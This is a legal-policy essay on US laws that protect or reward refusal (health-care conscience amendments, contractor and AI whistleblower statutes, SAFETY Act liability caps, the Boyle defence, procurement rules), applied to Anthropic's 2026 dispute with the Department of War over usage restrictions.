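Congress has sometimes protected refusal, and it has done so longest in health care. A hospital that declines to perform abortions can keep its federal funding, and the officials who distribute that money may not treat it worse for refusing. Other laws protect people who work for government contractors and report wrongdoing. Neither set of laws covers an AI company, but both address problems that Anthropic ran into in court.

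### The three conscience amendments

In 1972 a federal judge ordered a Catholic hospital in Billings, Montana, to allow a sterilisation, partly because the hospital had accepted federal construction money. Congress responded the next year, a few months after *Roe v. Wade*, with the first of the Church Amendments, named after Senator Frank Church. Under them, judges and officials cannot use certain federal health funding as a reason to make a hospital provide abortions or sterilisations. The amendments also protect the hospital's staff. For example, the hospital may not dismiss a surgeon for refusing to perform an abortion or for having lawfully performed one.

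The Coats-Snowe Amendment followed in 1996, after the body that accredits medical residencies decided to require abortion training in obstetrics. The Weldon Amendment is a condition in the annual law that funds the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the labour and education departments, so it lapses unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so every year since 2004, according to the Conscience Protection Act of 2025, a bill published by GovInfo.

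| | Church (from 1973) | Coats-Snowe (1996) | Weldon (from 2004) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may refuse | Individuals and institutions | Doctors, trainees and training programmes | Doctors, hospitals, insurers and other health-care organisations |
| What they may refuse | Mainly abortion and sterilisation | Performing, teaching, learning or referring for abortions | Providing, paying for, covering or referring for abortions |
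| Who must respect the refusal | Courts, officials and recipients of certain health funds | The federal government, and states and localities that take federal money | Federal agencies, states and localities funded by the yearly law |
| Reason required | Religious belief or moral conviction | None | None |

The Coats-Snowe and Weldon Amendments protect a hospital's refusal whether it acts out of faith or fear of lawsuits. Even the Church Amendments accept a secular moral conviction. Similar protection would suit an AI developer, whose reasons for restricting use may be partly ethical and partly technical.

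It is harder to say what counts as discrimination when the government is choosing a supplier. From 2006 the US Conference of Catholic Bishops ran a federal programme for victims of human trafficking and did not let its subcontractors use the money for abortion or contraception referrals. When HHS sought new applicants in 2011, it announced a strong preference for groups that would make such referrals, and the bishops lost the funding. The *Washington Post* reported that outside reviewers had scored their application above some of the winners'. HHS denied discriminating. It wanted a full range of services for people who had often suffered sexual violence, which is a reasonable aim for a funder, and no court ruled on whether its choice broke the Weldon Amendment. A Department of War that prefers vendors who accept "all lawful uses" could defend itself in much the same way.

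### Enforcement that changes with the president

Catherina Cenzon-DeCarlo, a nurse at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, said the hospital threatened her job to make her assist in an abortion in 2009. A federal appeals court rejected her claim under the Church Amendments the following year because Congress had not given individuals a right to sue. The Conscience Protection Act would add that right, but Congress has not passed it.

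Because nurses have no right to sue, they have to complain to the HHS civil rights office, which investigates complaints under all three amendments. The office usually tries to negotiate a change. If that fails, HHS can withhold money or ask the Justice Department to sue, and whether it does depends a lot on who is president. In 2019 the office found that the University of Vermont Medical Center had forced a nurse to help with an abortion. The Justice Department sued in December 2020, in the last weeks of the first Trump administration, and the Biden administration dropped the case in July 2021.

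HHS changed its position even more often in a dispute with California, though no change in the wording of the Weldon Amendment explains the reversals. In 2014 the state told insurers to cover abortion in their health plans. HHS found no violation of the amendment in 2016, reversed itself in January 2020, and announced in December 2020 that it would withhold $200 million in Medicaid funds every quarter. It withdrew the threat in August 2021.

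*HHS (Once Again) Ramps Up Enforcement of Religious Conscience Protections*, by the health-care lawyers O'Neal and Stevens (2025), describes the return to stricter enforcement in Trump's second term. HHS's civil rights office promised "vigorous enforcement" in a letter of 21 January, *Safeguarding Federal Conscience and Related Protections in Health Care* (2026). The same day, HHS (2026) announced that an Illinois law violated the Weldon and Coats-Snowe amendments. In March it opened investigations of 13 states that may have been requiring employers and health-plan sponsors to cover abortion. According to Religion Clause's *HHS Launches Investigations of 13 States for Violating Conscience Rights* (2026), those states may have relied on an interpretation of "health care entity" that HHS had since rescinded. In May the department revived a conscience division that Trump had created in 2018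 and the Biden administration had dissolved (Washington Examiner, *RFK Jr. reopens religious liberty division at HHS for anti-abortion conscience protections*, 2026).

Most of these cases concern hospitals and states. When a federal agency discriminates, the HHS office offers weak protection because it answers to the same president. But the victim needs the office less, because the Administrative Procedure Act allows a suit against a federal agency even when the statute it broke does not provide for lawsuits. An AI company protected by a similar law could therefore sue the agency directly, whereas the nurse in New York could not sue her hospital.

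### The Religious Freedom Restoration Act

Companies with religious objections can already use a stronger law, the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 (RFRA). It forbids the federal government to substantially burden a person's exercise of religion unless the burden is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a closely held company can be a "person" under RFRA. Hobby Lobby, a family-owned chain of craft shops, therefore did not have to provide insurance for four contraceptives that its owners believed could cause abortions.

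*Tanzin v. Tanvir* (2020) is closer to the Anthropic dispute. Several Muslim men said FBI agents had put or kept them on the No Fly List because the men refused to inform on their communities. The Supreme Court held unanimously that RFRA lets people seek damages from federal officials personally, a remedy the Court has denied to victims of retaliation for speech. Qualified immunity, a defence for officials who have not broken clearly established law, limits this remedy, and the agents later escaped liability through it.

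A developer owned by Quakers, who oppose war on religious grounds, might forbid any use of its model in weapons. If the Department designated the developer a supply-chain risk for keeping that restriction, the developer could sue under RFRA without proving that officials meant to punish its beliefs. A judge might well accept that military readiness is a compelling interest, but the Department would struggle to show that the designation was the least restrictive option when it could buy ChatGPT instead.

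Anthropic can't bring a claim under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act (RFRA) because its objections are secular. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), one of the cases whose test RFRA restored, the Supreme Court said that rejecting modern values as Henry David Thoreau did would not qualify for religious protection, because his choice was "philosophical and personal". In 2017 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia likewise refused to give Real Alternatives, a secular anti-abortion group, the exemption that churches had from the requirement to cover contraceptives. The Catholic theologians who backed Anthropic's petition for rehearing argued that its position conforms with Catholic teaching, Foretek reported, but RFRA protects the claimant's own religious exercise, so it does not cover a secular company that agrees with a church. If two developers wrote identical restrictions into their contracts,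 only the one with religious owners would have a claim.

### Whistleblowers who work for contractors

Two statutes protect the employees of government contractors. 10 U.S.C. § 4701 covers work for the Department of War and NASA, and 41 U.S.C. § 4712 covers most civilian agencies. An employer may not dismiss, demote or otherwise discriminate against an employee for reporting what the employee reasonably believes is:

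- gross mismanagement of a federal contract or gross waste of federal money;
- an abuse of authority, or a violation of law, related to a contract; or
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

These statutes protect employees who report to someone on a specified list, but not those who go straight to a newspaper. According to USAID OIG's *Whistleblower Protection Laws*, a guide from the inspector general of the US foreign-aid agency, the list includes members of Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, law enforcement, courts and the responsible manager inside the company.

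The employee complains to the agency's inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct and who normally has 180 days to report. The agency head then has 30 days to deny relief or order the contractor to undo the reprisal, which can mean reinstatement, back pay and legal costs. If the agency head denies relief, or 210 days pass without an order, the employee can sue the contractor in federal court and ask for a jury. PolicyRisk's *Title 41, §4712* puts the deadline for suing at two years after the denial or the end of the 210 days.

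The burden of proof favours employees. They have to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the reprisal, and they can do that by showing that the employer knew about the report and acted soon afterwards. The employer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. Employees sometimes win. *DOD Contractor Owes $1.2M In Whistleblower Suit, Jury Says* (Dupont, 2026) reports that a jury in a Colorado case found a defence contractor liable in October.

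Neither statute applies to intelligence agencies, and Section 4701 also excludes disclosures related to them, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4701*. This is a serious gap for AI because intelligence agencies have used Claude, and some of their uses are among the most likely to worry an engineer. A separate law, 50 U.S.C. § 3234, forbids reprisals against intelligence contractors' employees but does not let them sue.

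The larger gap is that these statutes protect the employee from the company but do not protect the company itself. Suppose an Anthropic engineer tells a Senate committee that an agency is misusing Claude. The statutes bar Anthropic from dismissing the engineer, but they do not stop the agency from dropping Anthropic as a supplier.

On 20 November 2026 President Trump ordered contractors to tell the White House at once about congressional requests concerning their work for the executive branch, and to withhold whatever the White House considers privileged. Will (2026), in *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, reported that agencies should consider terminating the contracts of companies that disobey, or debarring them. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) says the order does not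 displace employees' rights to approach Congress. An AI company therefore now takes a risk if it tells Congress how the military uses its model, while its employees, at least on paper, are still protected if they do.

### A bill that would count the contractor as a whistleblower

A bill now before Congress, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act (S. 4631), would partly close this gap. The Senate passed it without objection on 21 May 2026. The text in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) defines a "protected individual" to include the contractor as well as its employees. The bill would also remove the intelligence exclusions and protect a person who refuses an order that would require breaking a law, rule or regulation related to a contract. Employees already have some protection for refusing. The Employment Law Group's *Win More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases* (2026) says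 the False Claims Act covers employees who refuse to take part in conduct they believe is fraudulent.

The bill is the closest Congress has come to a general protection for contractors that refuse, but it would not have helped Anthropic much. Anthropic would have needed to point to a specific illegal order, because a company that rejects an "all lawful uses" term is not refusing to break the law.

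The remedies are also poorly suited to reprisals by the Department itself. The Senate text adds contractors to the list of protected people but keeps a procedure in which the agency head orders a contractor to make amends. That works when a large contractor has punished a small subcontractor. If the Department punished the contractor, the Secretary would be judging his own decision and would have no offending contractor to send the order to. The bill does direct him to propose discipline for officials who ask a contractor to carry out a reprisal. A company might still be able to sue the Department under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the bill does not explicitly provide for this.

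The two chambers have not agreed on a text. The House unanimously passed its own version, H.R. 5578, on 20 July (National Whistleblower Center, 2026). FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* reports that this bill leaves out intelligence contractors. On 30 November the House debated an amended S. 4631. A majority seemed to favour it in a voice vote, but the Republican who had moved the bill objected that too few members were present, and the House postponed the recorded vote (Bureaucracy Times, *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill*, 2026). If the House passes the amended bill, it has to go back to the Senate.

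### AI whistleblower laws

Congress is also considering the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect employees and independent contractors who report either a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI or an "AI violation". An AI violation includes breaking federal law. It also includes failing to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, so a worker could report a danger that no law yet addresses.

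A worker would complain to the Labor Department and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A worker who won would get reinstatement, twice the lost pay, and damages. The bill borrows its burden of proof from aviation whistleblower law, which is about as favourable to employees as the contractor statutes. It would also stop employers from using contracts to waive these rights. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, AI companies have allegedly used severance and non-disclosure agreements that discourage staff from speaking up.

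The bill protects reporting and helping with investigations, but not refusing to work. An engineer who declined to retrain Claude for autonomous weapons would be protected only if they also reported a danger, and then only for the report. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

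California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful AI models from punishing employees who handle safety risks for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company, and can sue for an injunction and legal fees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report internally.

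However, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". If Anthropic had given in and a member of its safety staff had warned the attorney general about lawful military uses of Claude, the definition probably would not have covered the danger.

Congress may override the state law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a House package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Representative Jay Obernolte, one of its sponsors, said in September that he hoped to combine its bills in time for a vote in December. It is unclear whether the package would also override SB 53's whistleblower provisions, which are part of California's labour code.

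### What would carry over to a usage restriction

If a law worded like the Weldon Amendment had protected Anthropic when it refused the "all lawful uses" term, the company would mainly have had to prove that its refusal caused its exclusion. The D.C. Circuit did find this, and the finding defeated Anthropic's speech claim. A developer that refused silently would have had the same protection, because the law would cover the refusal itself.

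The whistleblower statutes' burden of proof would help a company when government officials had several motives for acting against it. Under that standard, if Anthropic had shown that its refusal contributed to the exclusion, the Department would have needed clear and convincing evidence that it would have excluded the company anyway. Michael's memorandum would have been weak evidence of that because its reasons were mixed.

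Other parts transfer less easily. Congress could expect hospitals to know what "abortion" meant in a statute, but "mass surveillance" is much vaguer, as Michael and Amodei discovered in months of exchanging drafts. The inspector general's protection is also doubtful, because he works inside the Department and the Secretary decides what to do with his findings. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Department's inspector general along with more than a dozen others.

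The remedies in these laws are the hardest part to apply to companies. Reinstating a dismissed engineer is simple enough, but reinstating a company would mean making the Department use a model it says it distrusts. Weldon cuts off the offender's funds, which would be an absurd sanction against the military. Compensation is more realistic. The whistleblower statutes show that Congress is willing to make someone pay for a reprisal, though so far that has been the contractor.

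One conscience law covers the government's use of lethal force. Under 18 U.S.C. § 3597(b), prison staff and people who provide services to the Justice Department under contract may refuse to take part in a federal execution that is contrary to their "moral or religious convictions". The law seems to protect individuals rather than companies, because it refers to the convictions of "the employee", and it would not stop an agency from choosing another contractor. But it shows that Congress can excuse people with secular moral objections, including some who work under contract, from helping the government carry out lawful killings.

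### A supplier the military cannot easily replace

On one view, a right to refuse is tolerable in medicine because a patient whom one hospital turns away can usually go to another, but a company that sells the military a scarce capability should not have that right. In February 2026 the Department had no other AI model on its classified network, so Anthropic's restrictions could affect whole operations.

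Patients refused by one hospital cannot always go to another nearby. In some American towns the only hospital is Catholic, and the conscience amendments protect it just as they protect a hospital in a large city with nine others. Congress accepted that some patients would have to travel or go without the procedure. Critics consider this a defect in the amendments, and Congress could reasonably decide that the burden is too great when it would fall on soldiers.

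Scarcity is also a poor reason for excluding a supplier, because if the Department badly needs Claude, a designation leaves it with less of what it needs. Scarcity is a better reason for using the Defense Production Act. The Department could argue that making an example of Anthropic keeps other suppliers in line, and it may well be right, but that is punishment and has little to do with getting a scarce product. In any case, Claude was scarce only until the Department signed up Anthropic's rivals that spring.

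The objection is strongest when a supplier withdraws during an operation, because a unit in combat can't wait three months for a replacement. Malpractice law already restricts this kind of withdrawal by doctors, who may decline a new patient for almost any reason but may not abandon one during treatment without reasonable notice and a chance to find someone else. Anthropic's promise of an orderly handover would meet a similar duty if the company kept Claude running until the replacement worked.

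## Rewarding companies that keep safety standards

Conscience and whistleblower laws forbid punishment. A government can also reward companies financially for keeping safety standards, either by limiting the damages they owe when their products cause harm or by favouring careful suppliers when it buys. Federal law already contains tools of both kinds, but Congress and the courts designed them for products such as bomb detectors and helicopters. Some of them reward a company for building what the government asks for rather than for keeping its own standard.

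### Capped liability under the SAFETY Act

After the September 2001 attacks, Congress feared that companies would keep security products off the market because one failure during an attack could bankrupt the maker. In November 2002 it passed the SAFETY Act, which limits the liability of companies that sell approved anti-terrorism technology. The Department of Homeland Security's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006) set out the steps:

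1. The seller applies to the Department, with details of the technology and its insurance.
2. Once the application is complete, officials have 90 days, which they can extend by 45, to approve it, reject it or ask for more information. Among other things, they consider how well the technology works, how much the seller might owe if it failed, and whether the seller would deploy it without protection.
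3. If they approve, they designate the technology for five to eight years and fix the amount of insurance the seller must carry.
4. A seller that also wants certification submits safety and hazard analyses. Officials then review whether the design will perform as intended, matches the seller's own specifications and is safe for its intended use.

If a designated product fails during a terrorist attack, the seller's total liability is capped at the insurance figure, even if the seller has let the policy lapse. Victims cannot win punitive damages, and they can sue only the seller, in federal court.

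A seller whose product is certified is also presumed to qualify for the government contractor defence, which blocks most lawsuits over a product's design. Under the United States Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), a victim can overcome this presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when giving information to the Department during the review.

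AI products can qualify for SAFETY Act designation. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* reports that the Department of Homeland Security designated an AI system that screens bags for weapons. A general-purpose model fits less well, because the Act covers only technology designed, modified or bought "for the specific purpose" of preventing terrorism or limiting its harm. A version of Claude that an agency bought to detect bomb plots might meet that test.

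Even then, the cap applies only to an act of terrorism, which in most cases must cause harm inside the United States. It would not help a developer whose model selected the wrong target overseas. It also would not help a developer if a terrorist learned to build a weapon from its chatbot, because the product must have been in use against the attack.

The scheme could give safeguards some financial value. Each designation describes the technology it covers. If a product changes so much that it no longer fits the description, the seller must tell the Department, which can declare the changed product unprotected. A developer could therefore describe its safeguards in the application and, if an agency later asked it to remove them, answer that doing so would put its liability cap at risk. The rule would also inconvenience developers that release a new model every few months, though a change counts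 as approved if the Department doesn't act on the notice within 60 days.

The Act would be least dependable for a company in a public fight with the administration. The regulations make the Department's decision on designation final, with no right of appeal. Courts have also said little about how the Act's protections work. Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense* (2015) noted that the protections were still untested 13 years after the Act passed. The hotel company MGM Resorts invoked the Act after the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, but settled with the victims before a court decided whether the Act applied.

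### Indemnity for unusually hazardous work

Public Law 85-804, which Congress passed in 1958, lets an agency promise to pay claims that exceed a contractor's insurance if they arise from risks the contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear". The contractor requests this indemnity, identifies the risk and discloses its insurance, and a senior official decides whether granting it would help national defence. The indemnity has no fixed ceiling, but it does not cover wilful misconduct or bad faith by the company's top managers.

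Since 2003, before indemnifying anything that might qualify as anti-terrorism technology, most agencies have had to ask whether the SAFETY Act's protections would be enough and get the White House budget director's approval. The Department of Homeland Security notes that the Secretary of Defense can skip both steps if he finds an indemnity necessary for "timely and effective" military or intelligence operations.

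If the Department of War insisted on a use that a developer considered too unreliable, the developer could use the law to bargain by asking the Department to pay for any resulting harm. An official who believes the risk is small would give up little by agreeing. But an indemnity makes it cheaper for the company to accept the dangerous use. A company that refuses gets nothing from it, and the Secretary who wants the restriction removed also decides whether to grant the indemnity.

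### A defence for following specifications

Military suppliers can have a third kind of protection without applying for it. It comes from the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast in 1983 but could not get out and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing among other things that the escape hatch opened outwards, so that water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded $725,000. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a supplier is not liable under state law for the design of military equipment if:

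- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them; and
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that juries should not second-guess the trade-offs in a military design, such as safety against combat effectiveness. It also worried that a supplier facing liability would raise its price or "decline to manufacture the design specified by the Government". So the Court created the defence partly to stop companies from refusing such work. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the defence would protect a careless manufacturer if its design got a "rubber stamp" from an official who had never noticed the defect.

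This can favour a developer that gives way, as a hypothetical example shows. The Department specifies a targeting model that must never pause for human confirmation. One developer builds it, reports the error rate it measured, and is sued when the model picks out the wrong building. That developer has a good defence under *Boyle*, because the Department chose the feature that caused the harm. A second developer insists on its own safeguard, which makes the model wait for an operator's approval, and soldiers die because of the delay. It has no such defence, because it chose that feature itself.

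The second developer could protect itself by persuading the Department to put the safeguard into the specifications. The Court said that a design can reflect the government's judgement even if the contractor thought of it. But this works only if the Department agrees, and a developer that has to refuse has failed to get that agreement.

A company that gives way only on contract terms gets much less protection from liability. In *Boyle*, the Court said that an officer who orders stock helicopters by model number has made no judgement about the design of the escape hatch, so the maker would have no defence. A company that sells its standard AI model and only agrees to an "all lawful uses" term looks a lot like that maker.

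In April 2026, the Supreme Court confirmed in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* how narrow the defence is. A soldier had sued a contractor whose employee, a Taliban operative, carried out a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. The Army had found that the contractor failed to supervise the employee as instructed. Six justices let the suit go ahead because *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government told it to do what caused the harm. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, argued that state law should not govern how security is managed on a battlefield.

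*Boyle* does reward companies that disclose risks. The Court added the duty to warn because manufacturers would otherwise have a reason to hide risks that might lose them the contract. Anthropic's statement that its models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons is the kind of warning the rule requires. However, the warning helps the company in court only if it then builds the product anyway.

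### Safety in purchasing

One way an agency can reward safety through its purchasing is to make it an evaluation factor, for example by giving a fifth of the points in a competition to the quality of a bidder's testing. A careful developer could then win despite a higher price, and could protest if the agency ignored its own scoring rules. But the agency chooses the factors, and the military has already asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates", which would penalise some safeguards.

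An agency can also set a minimum safety standard that every bidder must meet. This helps a company that already spends money on testing, because rivals can no longer undercut it by skipping the tests. But a bidder gains nothing from exceeding the minimum, and under the competition rules the agency must be able to justify the standard by its own needs.

An agency can also rely on a certificate from someone else, as it does when it requires a cloud service to pass the government's security review. The SAFETY Act is a model for tying such a certificate to a purchase. An agency that plans to buy security technology can ask the Department of Homeland Security to confirm in advance that the technology meets the Act's technical criteria. The Department has 60 days to answer, and the winning bidder can then file a shorter application for liability protection. Congress could create a similar process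 for AI models that pass an agreed set of tests, so one review would help a developer win the contract and limit its liability.

All of these methods work better for tests than for usage restrictions. An agency may well want test results, which help it understand the model it is buying, but resent limits on what it may do with that model. Most scoring systems would rank a thoroughly tested model with no usage restrictions highest.

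The Department of War's January 2026 memorandum penalises vendors that restrict how their AI is used, by requiring a contract term that leaves no room for such restrictions. Guidance for civilian agencies is milder. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies that buy language models to obtain each vendor's acceptable-use policy and documentation about the model. A vendor must therefore disclose its restrictions but is not rewarded for them, and the General Services Administration's September clause may override those restrictions.

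The same 2025 guidance called for models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. *Executive Order N-5-26*, an analysis by the American law firm Akin, traces this policy to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which said AI systems "must be free from ideological bias". An official who saw a refusal as political could count it against the vendor.

### California's purchasing order

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) on 30 March 2026, four days after Lin first blocked the federal measures against Anthropic. He gave state agencies 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend new certifications in which companies would explain how they prevent misuse of their technology. The subjects include illegal content, harmful bias, and violations of civil liberties such as unlawful surveillance. A company could then cite a restriction on surveillance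 in its favour, whereas the Department of War treated such a restriction as a defect.

The order also requires the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal supply-chain designation. If the officer concludes that it is improper, two state agencies will issue guidance so that departments can "continue to easily procure from that company". The officer may also review other federal procurement changes and recommend a response.

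The order does not name Anthropic, although Piedmont Exedra's *Newsom orders government to consider AI harm in contract rules* (2026) linked the order to the dispute. The review covers "new" designations, so it may not apply to the two Anthropic received in early March. A favourable review would let the company keep its state customers, but it would not lift a federal exclusion or reassure a defence contractor. The company also could not sue if the officer got the review wrong, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

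Newsom also asked for reforms that would bar the state from contracting with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. A company that gave in to an unlawful federal demand could then lose state contracts. The ban would not apply to a company that accepted lawful surveillance, and a court might strike it down. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a state's refusal to buy from repeat violators of federal labour law, because the state was punishing them rather than acting as an ordinary buyer. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* warns that opponents may also attack the certifications as "onerous" under the President's December 2025 order against state AI rules.

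Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* praises government purchasing as faster than legislation and harder to undo than policy. Purchasing is clearly faster, but it is doubtful that it is harder to undo, because a new governor can revoke an executive order in a day and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

### Safe harbours in state frontier-AI laws

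A safe harbour shields a company from liability if it meets a stated standard. California's SB 53, which covers the most powerful AI models, does not contain one for harm to the public. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that the law does not focus on liability and limits fines to $1 million. This cap helps careful and careless developers alike. The law also lets a developer meet its duty to report safety incidents by following a federal standard that the state has recognised, but this only saves paperwork.

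Illinois considered a safe harbour for AI developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" caused by its model if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that critical harms include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and property damage of at least $1 billion. The bill stalled, and its last recorded action, on 22 May, sent it back to the Senate's Assignments Committee. Legislators passed another frontier-safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

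Under SB 3444, a developer would have met the publication requirements automatically if it agreed to follow the European Union's safety rules or signed a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. A hostile administration could have declined to sign such an agreement with a company in Anthropic's position, but the company could still have met the requirements by publishing its own protocol. It could also have dropped its usage restrictions for the military and kept the bill's legal protection, because none of these requirements depended on them.

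### A $200 million decision

Suppose the Department of War offers a developer a two-year agreement worth $200 million, the ceiling of Anthropic's 2025 award, if it drops two usage restrictions. Suppose also that 30% of that revenue would be profit, so refusing would cost the developer $60 million, and that Congress has created two rewards for companies that keep such restrictions.

The first reward is a liability cap. The developer thinks there is a 1% chance over the two years that its model will contribute to a disaster for which the developer owes $3 billion. The cap limits its liability to $500 million, which its insurance already covers. The cap therefore removes a 1% chance of paying another $2.5 billion, which is worth $25 million on average. Applying for the cap costs $5 million.

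The second is a purchasing preference. Civilian agencies will spend $1 billion on AI services over the same period, and the preference raises the developer's expected share from 20% to 25%. That adds an expected $50 million in sales and $15 million in profit.

| | Effect on profit |
|---|---|
| Refusing the agreement | −$60 million |
| Liability cap, after costs | +$20 million |
| Purchasing preference | +$15 million |
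| Balance | −$25 million |

Even together, the two rewards are not enough. If the chance of disaster were 2% instead of 1%, the cap would be worth $45 million after costs and the developer would break even. Nobody can estimate such a chance precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%, so a company could use these numbers to justify signing or refusing, whichever it preferred.

The example also assumes that the developer would lose both rewards by signing. Under the real SAFETY Act, it could generally have the cap even if it signed the military agreement, so the cap would give it no reason to refuse. If refusing also led to a designation that cost the developer $1 billion in other sales, it would lose a further $300 million in profit. Rewards of this size might change a close decision, but they can't offset punishment on the scale Anthropic described.

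### Objections to paying for safety

Critics of safe harbours worry that companies will write their own standards. Under the Illinois bill, for example, a developer could have earned protection largely by publishing a protocol it had drafted itself. Outsiders would also have had trouble judging whether the developer followed it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI labs disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for others to verify their claims.

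Legislators can answer part of this objection by tying the reward to an outside standard. A 2018 Ohio law, for example, gives companies a defence to some data-breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. AI has fewer settled standards, and official approval does not guarantee that a product works as claimed. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv, whose scanners have SAFETY Act designations, had exaggerated what the scanners could detect. Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* describes a school where a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was later used in a stabbing. When staff raised the sensitivity, the false-positive rate reached 50%.

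Rewards may also favour large, established companies. When the Department of Homeland Security asked for comments on its SAFETY Act rules, several respondents complained that only big firms could afford to apply. The Department shortened the form and created group approvals, under which later sellers of an approved type of technology do not have to prove its technical merits again. Similar approvals would help small AI companies if they could reuse test results for a shared model. A start-up that trains its own model would still have to pay for its own tests, so a government that wants competition may have to subsidise those tests.

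The most serious problem is that a liability cap weakens the incentive it is supposed to support. In the example above, suppose a $10 million testing programme would halve the 1% chance of disaster. Without the cap, the programme saves the developer an average of $12.5 million in uninsured losses, which is more than it costs. With the cap, the victims bear those losses and the developer saves only what its insurer takes off the premium, perhaps $2.5 million, so it would do better to skip the tests.

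A legislature could reduce this problem by making the tests a condition of the cap and withholding the cap from reckless companies. It should not copy the SAFETY Act's rule that the cap survives even if the seller drops its insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that liability and insurance can do much for AI safety. If they are right, a cap gives up less than the arithmetic suggests, but it is also a poor reward, because a company that isn't much worried about being sued will not give up a contract for protection against lawsuits.

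The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would make carelessness more expensive instead. Its *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026) would make developers pay for catastrophic harm even if nobody could prove negligence. Its *Product Liability Model Bill* (2026) would have courts consider a model's controls, safety protocols and testing when deciding whether it was defective. A developer with good safeguards would then have a better defence, and victims' compensation would not be capped.

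This approach seems better for civilian products. But both bills are for state legislatures, and *Boyle* displaces state law where the federal government has specified a military design. A developer that removed a safeguard on the Department's precise instructions could therefore escape the liability that would otherwise give it a reason to keep the safeguard.

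## What a law protecting AI companies would have to settle

No federal statute forbids an agency from punishing a company for refusing a lawful demand. Paying companies to keep safety standards does not prevent such punishment either. Members of Congress tried to prohibit it in 2026, but the broadest attempt failed in committee.

### The proposals of 2026

On 4 March the House Financial Services Committee met to renew the Defense Production Act. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, offered an amendment that he said would "prohibit agencies from retaliating against vendors and developers of high-risk technologies" (Capitol Releases). It would have protected vendors that limit the use of their technology to reduce risk to US citizens. The committee rejected it 25 to 16. Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026)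 reports that Warren Davidson, a Republican, objected to settling AI policy in a bill that both parties usually support. The chairman, French Hill, said the Act was for managing scarcity and worried about "undercutting all government authority".

Liccardo's description also leaves a gap. A ban on surveillance of Americans plainly protects United States citizens, but a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at foreigners might not, unless the company argued that unreliable weapons endanger American troops.

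A narrower proposal came closer to Anthropic's situation. In June George Whitesides, a California Democrat, offered an amendment to H.R. 8800, the House version of the annual defence authorization bill. Under the text from the House Armed Services Committee (2026), the Department could not use Section 3252 to exclude an American company for:

- exercising a right under a contract with a federal agency, or declining to waive or renegotiate one; or
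- declining to sign a contract on terms that a federal official proposed.

The Department would also have to give the company an unclassified summary of its grounds and 30 days to answer. If the Department faced an imminent threat, it could act first and send the notices within three days, but it still could not exclude a company for refusing a term.

This describes Anthropic's refusal almost exactly, but the amendment would have helped the company little. It does not apply to Section 4713, which the Department used on the same day as Section 3252. It also provides no remedy of its own, so a company would have to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act and could not win damages.

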